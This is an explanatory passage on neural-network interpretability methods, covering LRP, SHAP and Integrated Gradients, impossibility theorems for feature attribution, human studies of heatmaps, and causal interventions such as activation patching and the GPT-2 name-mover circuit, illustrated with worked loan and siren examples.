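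The theory behind LRP does not settle which rule to use. Its developers justified several rules with Deep Taylor Decomposition, which approximates each layer by a linear function around a reference point. Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, proved that if the reference points stay fixed under small changes to a layer's input, the result resembles gradient-times-input. If the points can move with the input, the theory can justify any map. Gibaru and Nyiri have since derived the main LRP rules from a single optimisation problem. They note that the derivation does not guarantee faithfulness, and the user must still choose a reference that determines the rule.

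### Reading the maps as pictures of what the network keeps

In *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) offer one explanation for why maps from Guided Backpropagation, RectGrad and the positive-only rule ignore the layers that make the decision. All three methods remove terms that point away from a layer's activations, so what remains resembles those activations and, closer to the input, the image. This happens even with random weights, and Zheng and colleagues proved it for a network with one hidden layer whose random weights favour no direction.

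They also tested a prediction that they say distinguishes their theory from the rank-one theorem. If relevance converged completely, no change to the top layers could alter the map. But when they set most of the top layers' weights to zero instead of randomising them, the maps lost much of their content. This result rules out complete convergence in VGG-16, but it may still fit Sixt and colleagues' finding that its upper layers can strengthen or weaken whole regions.

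In another experiment, they started the backward pass from only the largest or only the smallest activations in a layer. For high layers, the maps were nearly the same. This counts against Binder and colleagues' suggestion that maps change little after scrambling because large activations keep their influence.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that these maps show which parts of the image the network has kept, and that people should not read them as scores of importance. In one example, a network mistook a magnifying glass for a tub, and maps from successive layers showed colour and background fading while a drain and a human figure became more prominent. Such maps can suggest where an error began, even if they can't distinguish one class from another.

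### Relevance in transformers

Recent versions of LRP for transformers mostly avoid the positive-only rule. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) computes relevance as the input times a modified gradient, which matches the ε-rule apart from a rescaling at each layer. This keeps negative contributions, so the rank-one theorem does not apply.

Transformers pose a different problem because they multiply activations together. Their attention layers multiply values, which carry the information, by attention weights, which determine how much each word draws on the others. AttnLRP, a method for transformers, splits a product's relevance equally between its two factors. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the scores then depend on the order of multiplication. For 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, computing (2 × 3) × 4 gives the numbers scores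 of 6, 6 and 12, while 2 × (3 × 4) gives them 12, 6 and 6.

An alternative called CP-LRP treats the attention weights as constants and sends all the relevance through the values. You et al. tested both methods on film reviews that a BERT model had classified, comparing the relevance each method gave a word with the effect of removing that word. On short reviews, the correlation was 0.52 for CP-LRP and 0.22 for AttnLRP, but on longer reviews it was about 0.25 for both.

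## Can an attribution tell a user what the network would do if the input changed?

You et al. checked relevance scores by removing words from film reviews and running the model again. A rejected loan applicant might similarly want to know whether the network would have granted the loan if their income had been higher or their debt lower. Many people try to answer this from an attribution. If income has a positive score for "refuse", they conclude that more income would make refusal more likely.

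That conclusion is wrong for the loan network. With the successful applicant as the baseline, the rejected applicant's income had a positive score for "refuse", but a small increase in income would lower the refuse logit.

A user who knows the baseline can correct for this mistake. But Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for a family of methods that includes Integrated Gradients and SHAP, no rule based only on the scores is guaranteed to predict the network's response to a changed input better than guessing would.

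### SHAP, completeness and linearity

SHAP is a widely used method based on the averaging rule from economics described earlier. It switches the features from their baseline values to their actual ones in every possible order, and assigns each feature the average change in output that switching it causes.

The baseline is the successful applicant, with a debt of 1,000 dollars, an income of 2,000 and a refuse logit of −7. If debt switches first, the logit rises by 4 to −3, and switching income then raises it by 6 to 3. If income switches first, income adds 4 and debt adds 6. Each feature's SHAP score is the average of 4 and 6, which is 5, close to its score from Integrated Gradients.

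SHAP usually averages over many baselines from the training data. Twenty features can be switched in more than 10^18 orders, so software estimates the average from a sample. Sarpong and Commey describe two ways to fill in the features that have not yet switched. The marginal version uses baseline values regardless of the other features, which can produce unrealistic combinations. The conditional version uses only values that occur together with the features already switched. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem covers the marginal version, which is more common.

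SHAP and Integrated Gradients share two properties:

- **Completeness**, as in the siren example: the scores add up to the output minus the baseline's average output.
- **Linearity:** if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the score that its own function would give it.

### Two functions with the same score

With only one feature, completeness requires its score to equal the output at the input minus the output at the baseline, however the network behaves between those two points.

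Suppose the baseline is 0 and the input is 1. One function rises in a straight line from 0 at x = 0 to 1.2 at x = 0.8, then falls, passing through 1 at x = 1. Another function is f(x) = x.

| Function | Output at 0 | Output at 0.8 | Output at 1 | Output at 1.1 | Attribution | Slope at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises, then falls | 0 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | −1 |
| Rises steadily | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 | 1 |

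Both attributions are 1, but a small increase in x lowers the first output and raises the second.

Two functions can also behave identically near the input and get different scores. If we keep the second function the same from x = 0.8 upwards but change it below that so that it equals 3 at x = 0, its attribution becomes 1 − 3 = −2, even though increasing x from 1 still raises the output.

An input with a score of zero can still affect the output. Any function with equal outputs at 0 and 1 gets a score of zero, however steep it is at 1. Bilodeau and colleagues cite research on cancer drug trials in which the researchers took Shapley values (the kind of average that SHAP computes) close to zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on the trial's measure of survival. But such an average can also be close to zero because a rule helps in some combinations and harms in others.

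### What the theorem rules out

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's task as a choice between two hypotheses. The user picks a feature and a range around its current value, and asks, for instance, whether the output rises or falls as the feature increases within that range. A rule then maps the attribution to an answer, possibly with some randomness.

A rule's score is the sum of two numbers, its lowest chance of being right about any model whose output rises and its lowest chance of being right about any model whose output falls. Tossing a coin scores 50% + 50%, and always answering "rises" scores 100% + 0%. Any rule that ignores the model scores 100% in total, and the theorem states that no rule based on a complete and linear attribution can score higher.

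The two functions in the table show why. Suppose a rule answers "falls" 70% of the time when the attribution is 1. It is right 70% of the time for the first function and 30% for the second. Changing the 70% raises accuracy on one function and lowers it by the same amount on the other.

Bilodeau and colleagues proved this in general by showing that a function can behave in any way near the input and still receive any score. They keep the function fixed within the user's range and change its slope outside that range until its average output over the baseline gives the score they want. For a model with many features, they add together one such function per feature. Each feature keeps its score because the attribution method is linear.

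The proof assumes that at least some of the baseline values lie outside the range the user is asking about, which is usually true when the baseline is a black image or a varied training set. It also assumes that the set of possible models is rich enough to include functions that bend as the proof requires. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition, but linear models do not. A linear model's attributions do show the effect of a change once the user takes the baseline into account.

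### Why the plain gradient can answer a narrower question

The plain gradient is not a complete attribution, since both detectors in the siren example got a slope of zero. Its incompleteness is an advantage here, because a gradient doesn't have to account for the difference from a distant baseline. In the table, the slopes of −1 and 1 correctly indicate what a small increase in the input would do.

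Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for small enough changes, a user can tell from the gradient whether the output is sensitive to a feature. Integrated Gradients and SHAP don't guarantee this, however small the change, because the network's behavior near the baseline still affects their scores.

How small a change must be for the slope to predict its effect depends on the function. If a function rises with a slope of 1 until x = 1.01 and then turns downwards, its slope at x = 1 is still 1, but increasing x by 0.1 could lower the output. A user considering a change of a certain size can't tell from the slope alone whether the function bends within that range.

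### Are trained networks better behaved?

The theorem's main limit is that it concerns the worst case. A rule could fail on a few contrived functions and still work for most networks that people train. Knowledge about the model can also help. For example, if a lender has built its network so that more income can never raise the refuse logit, the user already knows the direction of the effect.

Bilodeau and colleagues therefore looked at average cases as well. For example, the function ax² − x has slope 2a − 1 at the input 1. If the baseline values average 0 and their squares average 0.75, the attribution there is 0.25a − 1. The slope and the attribution have opposite signs when a is between 0.5 and 4, which happens about 31% of the time if a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for a family of simple functions like these, the signs disagree at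 least a quarter of the time.

They also tested real networks on five tabular datasets, covering wines, credit applications, chess, proteins and shellfish, and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each dataset, chose 20 examples, and varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. This showed whether raising the feature increases the output more than lowering it does, and whether the output is unusually sensitive to the feature. They then checked how well each method's scores predicted these results.

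SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but in many cases they were no better than guessing. For Integrated Gradients, a baseline of average values generally did worse than a baseline of minimum values, and a user would have no way to know this in advance.

On images, every method performed close to chance. This is weaker evidence about ordinary heatmaps than it may seem, because the tests treated each pixel as a separate feature. People reading a heatmap usually care about whole regions, such as a bird's head, and one pixel rarely has much effect on its own.

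### Asking the network instead

Bilodeau and colleagues propose changing the input and running the network again instead. If an applicant wants to know the effect of earning 200 dollars more, one extra run gives the exact answer. For a question about a range of values, the user needs more runs and a limit on how quickly the output can change.

Suppose a feature can vary over a range of length 1, and the output changes by at most 1 per unit of the feature. If the output moves 0.1 away from its starting value anywhere in the range, it differs from that value over a stretch at least 0.1 long. A randomly chosen value of the feature then has at least a 10% chance of revealing the change, and the chance that 50 such values all miss it is at most about 0.5%. If the network ignores the feature, none of these values changes the output, so the test never gives a false positive.

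The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that, under similar assumptions, testing 10 pixels of a watermark would take roughly 20,000 runs to detect a 1% change in the output more than 90% of the time. They acknowledge that this is inefficient and suggest that methods designed for one specific question could do better.

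Another response is to give up completeness. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) calls it overly restrictive and keeps only linearity. It starts with very simple models that output 1 inside a region and 0 elsewhere, whose explanations seem clear, and builds attributions for complex models from them.

### Rankings that change when the network is retrained

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, describe Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. This is a mistake, since SHAP has both properties. Their own theorem concerns a different problem, how to rank correlated features.

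Income and the ratio of debt to income, for example, are often strongly correlated in lending data. Two networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights may predict equally well, even if one relies more on income and the other more on the ratio. Caraker and colleagues consider three requirements for a ranking:

- **Faithful:** if one feature has a higher attribution than another in a model, the ranking puts it higher.
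- **Stable:** the ranking stays the same for every retrained model.
- **Complete:** the ranking puts every pair of features in order, without ties. (This has nothing to do with whether scores add up to the output.)

No ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete if training can produce models that order two features in opposite ways. A stable and complete ranking must put the same one of those two features first for every model, so it is unfaithful to any model with the opposite order. Caraker and colleagues verified this short proof by computer.

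The important assumption is that either of two correlated features can rank first. They argue that this is unavoidable if the features are interchangeable in the data and a randomised training method treats them alike, in which case each ranks first half the time. In real data, one feature may be a consistently better predictor, and the order may then be stable. Still, Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. On a breast cancer dataset, the order of one pair of features differed between retrained models about 48% of the time.

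The proposed remedy is to average the attributions over at least 25 retrained models and report a tie when two features are interchangeable. The averaged ranking describes what the training method usually produces. It may not describe the particular network that refused an applicant, whose attributions stay the same when other networks are trained. But if a credit agency has to rank an applicant's data by influence, as the Wiesbaden court required of SCHUFA, the applicant could get a different ranking after the next retraining, even if the data has not changed.

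### Can people find faults with attributions?

A user may not need an exact prediction. A heatmap could still be useful if it draws attention to a suspicious part of an image, and researchers have tested this by deliberately introducing faults into networks.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained a network to tell birds from dogs using pictures in which every bird had a sky background and every dog a bamboo forest. When shown the backgrounds without any animals, the network still classified 97% of them correctly, so it had learned to use the background. Most of the 15 attribution methods they tried gave the background a lot of weight, which revealed this fault.

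The maps were much less useful for finding wrong labels. The researchers swapped the labels of 10% of the training images and compared the maps for those images with maps from a network trained on the correct labels. The two sets of maps looked alike for every method, with SSIM values between 0.73 and 0.99.

They then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. The participants saw images, predictions and heatmaps, and said, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), whether they would recommend each network for sale. Those who saw gradient or SmoothGrad maps gave a normal network a median rating of 4 and a network that relied on backgrounds a median of 2. With Integrated Gradients, the median was 3 for both. Some participants still recommended the faulty network.

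Participants firmly rejected networks trained on wrong labels or with a scrambled top layer, but mostly because they could see that the predictions were wrong. Adebayo and colleagues note that this result may be specific to dog breeds. People who can't judge the predictions might rely more on the attribution maps.

### Faults that nobody suspects

In the background experiment, the suspicious feature was visible in the images. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when users don't know what to look for. They trained networks to estimate age groups from X-rays of hands, and in some cases added a hospital tag to every training image of a child before puberty. A network trained with these tags would assign other X-rays to that age group if they had the tag.

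The table gives the SSIM between each method's maps and an ideal map that highlights only the tag. The X-ray has a tag in both columns.

| Method | Network relies on the tag | Network ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 |

All four methods highlighted the tag when the network relied on it. They also highlighted it considerably when the network did not, so a user could easily suspect a sound network of relying on the tag. Guided Backpropagation had the highest score in both columns, which fits its tendency to reproduce whatever is in the image.

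If an X-ray has no tag, no map can highlight one. The researchers compared the maps that faulty and normal networks produced for such X-rays. For Guided Backpropagation, the maps were very similar, with an SSIM of 0.75. The maps from the other three methods differed more, with an SSIM of 0.35 to 0.39, but a user with just one network would have nothing to compare them with. A blurred background was hard to detect even for someone who suspected it, because blur is not an object that a map can highlight.

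They also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. They warned some participants that the dog-breed classifier might rely on irrelevant cues. When the classifier relied on such a cue, people who saw only its predictions gave it a median rating of 4 out of 5. Those who saw SmoothGrad maps gave it a 3, whether or not they had received the warning. The maps made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the classifier.

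The only group with a median of 2 had received the warning and used TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a concept chosen by the user affects the output. Because the user has to choose the concept first, TCAV is most useful to someone who already suspects a particular concept. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, proposes a different way to measure whether explanations reveal unknown cues, and argues that some of them may.

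### Can people predict what a model will do?

Two studies from 2026 asked people to predict a model's decisions. In the first, *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues varied how accurate the explanations were. They simulated both the data and the classifier, so they knew exactly which part of each input determined its class. The inputs were line graphs of made-up measurements, which prevented participants from using prior knowledge.

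Each of the 200 participants saw heatmaps that overlapped with the decisive part of the graph by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. They practised on 20 graphs with feedback, then predicted the class of 20 more without it. The 70% and 55% groups did about equally badly, and both predicted less accurately than the 100% group. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive.

Accurate maps therefore helped, but even with fully correct maps, only some participants predicted well above chance. Some people who predicted well described the wrong pattern when Baer and colleagues asked what the classifier had used. Participants' ratings of how well they understood the classifier were related to their accuracy only in the group with fully correct maps.

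Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *CoAX*, found clearer benefits. Their 335 participants predicted a model's classifications of wines, forests or people's incomes from five features. One group got no explanations, a second saw how important each feature was, and a third saw attributions from SHAP or LIME, with bars for and against each class. (The researchers had excluded another 165 people who failed a comprehension check.)

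Participants who saw attributions generally predicted better than those who saw no explanations, though the results varied somewhat between datasets. People who had practised with either kind of explanation also kept an advantage when they had to predict without it, so they had evidently learned something about the model.

While the attributions were visible, participants probably got most of the benefit by adding up the bars and choosing the class with the larger total. Their answers fitted this strategy, which works because, given completeness, the total is nearly enough to determine the answer. When the attributions disappeared, only 32% to 65% of the sessions still fitted it. With the importance scores, which have no sign, 22% to 35% fitted a strategy that ignored the explanation.

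Bin Rawshan and colleagues also built a computer model of these strategies and used it to simulate participants who saw other kinds of attributions. Of four methods, input gradients helped the simulated participants least in predicting the current output. This result comes only from a simulation, but it fits the mathematics, since gradients do not add up to the output.

Participants in these two studies had to predict the class of the input they were shown, but not how the output would respond to a change in one feature. Someone who adds up the scores would correctly predict an output of 1 for both functions with baseline 0 and input 1, but could not tell from the scores which output falls when the input rises to 1.1.

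## What does intervening inside a network show that a gradient does not?

Bilodeau and colleagues recommended changing the input and running the network again instead of guessing from scores how the network would respond. Researchers can also change values inside the network, by setting a hidden unit to zero or copying its activation from another run, and see what happens to the output.

Gradients are causal, as these experiments are, though people sometimes describe them as mere correlations. The refuse logit's slope of 3 for the loan applicant's debt is the effect of a very small intervention on the debt. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, interpret Integrated Gradients in the same way, as an average of "limiting" causal effects along the path from the baseline to the input.

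A probe, unlike a gradient, is correlational. It is a simple model that researchers train to read some piece of information from a network's activations. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a network that adds three numbers and has three hidden units. One unit computes the sum of the first two numbers, another computes the sum of all three, and the last passes on the third number. Only the unit with the full sum affects the output. A probe can read the sum of the first two numbers perfectly, although the network never uses it. The output's gradient with respect to the unit that computes this sum is zero, which correctly reflects that the unit has no effect.

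An intervention can show the effect of larger changes than a gradient describes, made to any parts of the network the experimenter chooses. Suppose a siren sounds when either of two smoke detectors is on. When both are on, the siren's gradient with respect to each detector is zero, yet switching both off silences it. The experimenter also has to choose a replacement value, such as zero, an average or the value from another input, and the result depends on that choice.

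### Setting a value instead of observing it

The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes do(X = x) for setting a variable X to the value x, as opposed to observing that it has this value. To apply this notation to the loan network, we can write the network as four equations:

- A = ReLU(debt − income)
- B = ReLU(4 × income − debt)
- refuse = 2A − B
- grant = 0.5A + B

A structural causal model is a set of equations, each of which determines one variable from others. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) represents a deep network in this form, with one equation for each layer.

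The intervention do(A = 0) replaces the equation for A with A = 0 and leaves the other three equations unchanged. Earlier, this change lowered the rejected applicant's refuse logit from 3 to −1, which turned the refusal into a loan.

Setting A to 0 gives a different refuse logit from observing that A is 0. Among people who earn 1,000 dollars a month, A is 0 only for those who owe 1,000 dollars or less. Their B is at least 3, so their refuse logit is −3 or lower. The intervention gives −1 because B still reflects a debt of 3,000 dollars.

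The slope of the refuse logit for A fits the same notation. It is the limit of

[refuse under do(A = 2 + ε) − refuse under do(A = 2)] / ε

as ε shrinks to zero, which is 2.

A researcher can run a network on the same input with and without a change and keep everything else identical. Doctors have to compare groups of patients instead, because they can't give the same patient a drug and a placebo at the same moment. Geiger and colleagues point out that with a network, the usual obstacles to finding causes, such as variables that nobody can observe, therefore don't arise. The difficulty is finding regularities that a person can understand among all the details.

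### Changing a word

Much of this research uses sentences that a model must finish, such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The next word should be "Mary", because she receives the drink. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers and about 124 million weights, completes such sentences.

They measured the recipient's logit minus the giver's. Across 100,000 sentences the average difference was 3.56, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John". The recipient's logit was higher in 99.3% of them. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only 79.7% for the same model and task. That test may have required the right name to have a higher logit than every other word, not just the other name.

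The simplest intervention is to change the input. If we replace the second "John" with "Mary", the right answer becomes "John". If the model switches its answer, it must be responding to who gives the drink, and we can learn this without looking inside it. But the experiment doesn't show which parts of the network keep track of the giver.

### Removing a part

Ablation removes a part's contribution. Zero ablation sets the part's activation to 0, as do(A = 0) did for the loan applicant. If the output changes, the part was necessary for the original output, at least when the rest of the network is left intact.

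Wang and colleagues object that zero is an arbitrary value, since later parts of a network may depend on an activation's usual level, which may be far from zero. They found that zero ablation gave noisy results, so they used mean ablation, which replaces an activation with its average over many inputs. This removes the information that varies between the inputs and keeps what they have in common. For instance, if part of the network is passing on a name, mean ablation can remove which name it is but keep the information that it is a name.

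The choice of inputs to average over also matters. Every sentence of the Mary and John type repeats one name, so an average over these sentences would preserve the information that a name is repeated. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with the same grammar but three different names.

Suppose the average value of unit A over all loan applicants is 1. Mean ablation then gives our applicant a refuse logit of 1 and a grant logit of 1.5, compared with −1 and 1 under zero ablation. The applicant gets the loan either way, but the margin is 0.5 under mean ablation and 2 under zero ablation.

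Ablation can show that a part matters without showing why. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) discuss a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The model has to detect that the text is in English, that it is about the Colosseum and that it states a location. Ablating a part that handles any of these could make the answer wrong.

### Copying an activation from another run

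Activation patching lets the experimenter choose which piece of information to change. For the Mary and John sentence it works as follows:

1. Run the network on the original sentence, called the clean input, and save the activations.
2. Choose a corrupted input, which differs in one respect and has a different answer, such as the same sentence with Mary giving the drink.
3. Run the network on the corrupted input, but replace one activation with the saved one.
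4. Let the rest of the network run, and compare the output with those of the two ordinary runs.

Researchers usually repeat this for many parts and summarise each result as the fraction of the original behaviour that the copy restores:

recovered fraction = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John" is 3 on the clean input and −3 on the corrupted one. If copying one activation raises this difference to 1.8, the recovered fraction is (1.8 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 4.8 / 6 = 0.8. A fraction of 0 means the copy had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the clean result. The fraction can also be negative or greater than 1. Asiaee limits it to between 0 and 1, which makes the statistics easier but hides such cases.

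The corrupted sentence determines what the experiment can find. These examples follow Heimersheim and Nanda's list:

| Corrupted sentence | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave… | The recipient's name and its place in the sentence |
| John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave… | The recipient's name, but not its place |
| Mary and John went to the store, Alice gave… | Whether any name is repeated |
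| Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave… | All of these |

If a part does the same thing for both sentences, copying its activation makes no difference, even if the part is important. The first two experiments would therefore not reveal a part that detects that the next word should be a name.

In the loan network, for example, the clean input is the rejected applicant, with A = 2 and B = 1. The corrupted input is the successful applicant who owes 1,000 dollars and earns 2,000 a month, with A = 0 and B = 7. The refuse logit minus the grant logit is 1 for the rejected applicant and −14 for the successful one.

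Copying A = 2 into the successful applicant's run raises the difference from −14 to −11, a recovered fraction of 3/15, or 0.2. Copying B = 1 instead raises it to −2, a recovered fraction of 12/15, or 0.8. Most of the difference between the two applicants therefore passes through unit B. Neither copy changes the decision, because both differences are still negative, so a high recovered fraction does not guarantee that the output has flipped.

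Statisticians call this calculation causal mediation analysis. It divides the effect of a cause, here the change of applicant, among the intermediate variables that transmit it. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) argues that interpretability research has lacked a common foundation and proposes mediation analysis as one. In most networks the shares don't add up to 1, but they do in the loan network because its outputs are weighted sums of A and B.

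### Necessary or sufficient?

We can also copy activations the other way, from the corrupted run into the clean one. If we copy A = 0 from the successful applicant's run into the rejected applicant's, the difference falls from 1 to −2 and the network grants the loan. It also grants the loan if we copy B = 7 instead. Given this comparison, each unit's activation was therefore necessary for the refusal, although neither was sufficient to cause one in the successful applicant's run.

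Heimersheim and Nanda state that copying an activation from a clean run into a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore a behaviour. Copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary to maintain that behaviour, and an activation can pass either test without passing the other.

The three siren networks show how intervening differs from using gradients. Integrated Gradients gave each detector a score of 0.5 in all three. To intervene, we take a clean input with both detectors on and a corrupted input with both off, then copy one detector's setting from one input to the other.

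| Network | Copy "on" into the run with both off | Copy "off" into the run with both on |
|---|---|---|
| Either detector is enough | Output rises from 0 to 1 | Output stays at 1 |
| Each adds half | Output rises from 0 to 0.5 | Output falls from 1 to 0.5 |
| Both are needed | Output stays at 0 | Output falls from 1 to 0 |

One detector is sufficient but not necessary when either is enough, and necessary but not sufficient when both are needed. The plain gradients at the two starting points happen to predict all six results correctly, but they don't predict the effect of switching both detectors off together. Starting with both on, the gradients would suggest that the output falls by 0 in the first network and 2 in the last, but it falls by 1 in each.

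Sources use the terms differently. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) uses them as Heimersheim and Nanda do, but Mechanistic Validity's reference page *Structural Causal Models (Pearl Causal Hierarchy)* treats copying from clean to corrupted as evidence of necessity. The first row of the table is a counterexample, because copying "on" for one detector restores the whole output even though the other detector would have been enough.

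Sufficiency also means less for parts near the output. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early part copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later unit combines the two words and raises the logit for "Prize". Copying only the later unit's activation from the clean run into the corrupted run restores the answer, because that activation already contains the result of the earlier step. Copying the final logits always gives a recovered fraction of 1 but explains nothing. Copying activations from the corrupted run into the clean run would find the early part too.

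### The Mary and John circuit

Wang and colleagues combined these methods to trace how GPT-2 small finds the recipient. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) still describes the study as the standard for tracing a mechanism by hand.

The study focused on attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information from one word's position to another's. GPT-2 small has 144 of them. Wang and colleagues concluded that a group of heads, which they call a circuit, carries out a simple procedure of finding the names, ruling out the repeated one and giving the other as the answer. Three kinds of head do most of the work:

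- **Duplicate token heads** act at the second "John" and signal that this name has occurred before, and where.
- **S-inhibition heads** (S stands for "subject") carry this signal to the end of the sentence, where it steers the next heads away from "John".
- **Name mover heads** draw on the remaining name, "Mary", and raise its logit.

Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the output, looking first for heads that directly affected the logits, then for heads that influenced those, and so on. Ordinary patching can't distinguish a head that affects the output directly from one that does so by changing a later head, so they used path patching, which replaces an activation only along chosen routes through the network.

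To check what the heads do, they also simulated a name mover head attending only to a certain name. That name's logit was among the five highest more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. Each head acts only at particular words, so the circuit uses 1.1% of all head and word-position pairs. When Wang and colleagues mean-ablated all the other heads, the average logit difference fell only from 3.56 to 3.10, or 87% of the original.

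Such a close match doesn't prove that a circuit is complete. A smaller circuit, without two of the classes of heads, matched the full model about as well. Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from both the circuit and the whole model to check whether the two still behaved alike. They did when the removed heads were chosen at random or made up a whole class. But a targeted search found sets of heads whose removal left the circuit and the model up to 3.09 apart in logit difference, nearly as much as the original logit difference, so the circuit was evidently still missing some of the mechanism. Finding all of it is hard partly because other heads can take over when the name movers are removed.

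The circuit also led to a new prediction: if the model rules out a name because it is repeated, repeating the recipient's name should cause errors. Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John gives the drink. The model then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated John's name instead, the rate was only 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found this weakness by trial and error, but the result still supports their account.

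Asiaee later measured how much of the behaviour various circuits restore when their activations are copied from clean to corrupted runs. Circuits of 3 to 13 heads restored between 0.959 and 0.972 of it on average, and the smallest consisted only of name movers. The name movers' copied activations already contain the results of earlier heads, as in the "Nobel Peace Prize" example, so this does not show that three heads produce the behaviour on their own.

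### When a model has chosen but not yet answered

In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) used patching to check what probes had found in two newer language models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. The models answered questions with four options labelled A to D, which requires choosing an option and then producing its letter.

Immediately after the last option, a probe could already predict which option the model would choose. Wong and colleagues shuffled the letters and left the options in place to test whether the probe was detecting the option's position in the list or its letter. The probe still identified the right position but no longer the right letter. Near the end of the prompt, it identified the right letter but no longer the right position. They conclude that the models first choose an option and only later attach a letter to it.

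They then took the part of the activations that the probe reads and copied it from a clean run into a corrupted one. Copying it right after the last option had a negligible effect on the answer, but when they copied it at the opening bracket just before the answer, the recovered fraction rose sharply and sometimes exceeded 1. The probe alone would not have revealed this difference.

The negligible effect does not prove that nothing after the options matters until the end, because the copy changed only the directions that the probe reads, and the models may use the same information in another form. In another experiment, Wong and colleagues copied one number per option, indicating whether that option was correct. The correct answer had a different letter in the clean and corrupted prompts. Copying each number to the option with the same letter gave a recovered fraction of 0.87 for Llama and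 0.45 for Qwen, while copying it to the option with the same content gave almost 0 for both. So some information from the options influences the answer, but it seems to depend on the letters.

### Testing a whole algorithm

A recovered fraction measures how much a part matters, but two parts can matter equally and do different things. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that adds 3, 4, 5 and 2. One hidden unit computes 3 + 4 and another computes 5 + 2, so both have an activation of 7. Integrated Gradients gives both units a score of 7, although they add different numbers. (In such a simple network, the slopes of each unit for the four inputs would reveal this.)

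Geiger and colleagues propose testing a hypothesis about the whole computation instead. The researcher writes a simple algorithm, matches each of its variables to a place in the network, and checks whether corresponding interventions on the algorithm and the network have the same effects. If they do, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and we suspect that it computes (1 + 2) + 3 by adding the first two numbers and then the third. We also suspect that a certain group of units contains the sum of the first two. We run the network on (4 + 5) + 8 and copy the activations of these units into the run on (1 + 2) + 3. If the hypothesis is right, the 3 from 1 + 2 becomes the 9 from 4 + 5, and the network should output 9 + 3 = 12. Other possibilities predict other outputs:

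| What the units contribute | Output after copying |
|---|---|
| Nothing that the network uses | 6 |
| The first number | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| The sum of the first two numbers | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| The sum of the last two numbers | 1 + 13 = 14 |
| The sum of all three numbers | 17 |

The answer of 12 is not the correct sum for either input. It is what the algorithm gives if only its intermediate sum changes.

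One correct prediction is not enough. Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with 4, 5 and 6 as the second input. Here, a network that added the last two numbers first would also output 12, because 1 + (5 + 6) = 12. They therefore require the prediction to hold for every pair of inputs. With numbers from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 possible inputs and a million ordered pairs. The place that holds the third number needs a similar test.

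If the network passes the copying test, the researcher has learned what the units represent and how the network uses that information. Copying shows that the sum affects the output, which a probe can't show. The size of the change also shows that the network adds the sum to the third number, and a single importance score can't reveal that.

### How well do real networks match?

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, ran this test on a version of GPT-2 small that they had trained to add three numbers from 1 to 10 without errors. To look for the intermediate sum, they used a technique from *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), which searches for combinations of activations that behave like a chosen variable when copied, rather than assuming that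 particular units hold it. They then calculated the share of interventions in which the network's output matched the algorithm's prediction.

The network kept the three numbers separate up to layer 4 and had added all of them by layer 11. Between those layers, adding the first two numbers first matched the network's computation better than adding any other pair first, but the match was only partial. Pîslar and colleagues think this order has an advantage because GPT-2 reads from left to right, so when it processes the second number, it can use the first but not the third. The network moved from one step to the next over more than one layer, and at a given layer it seemed to have reached different stages for different inputs.

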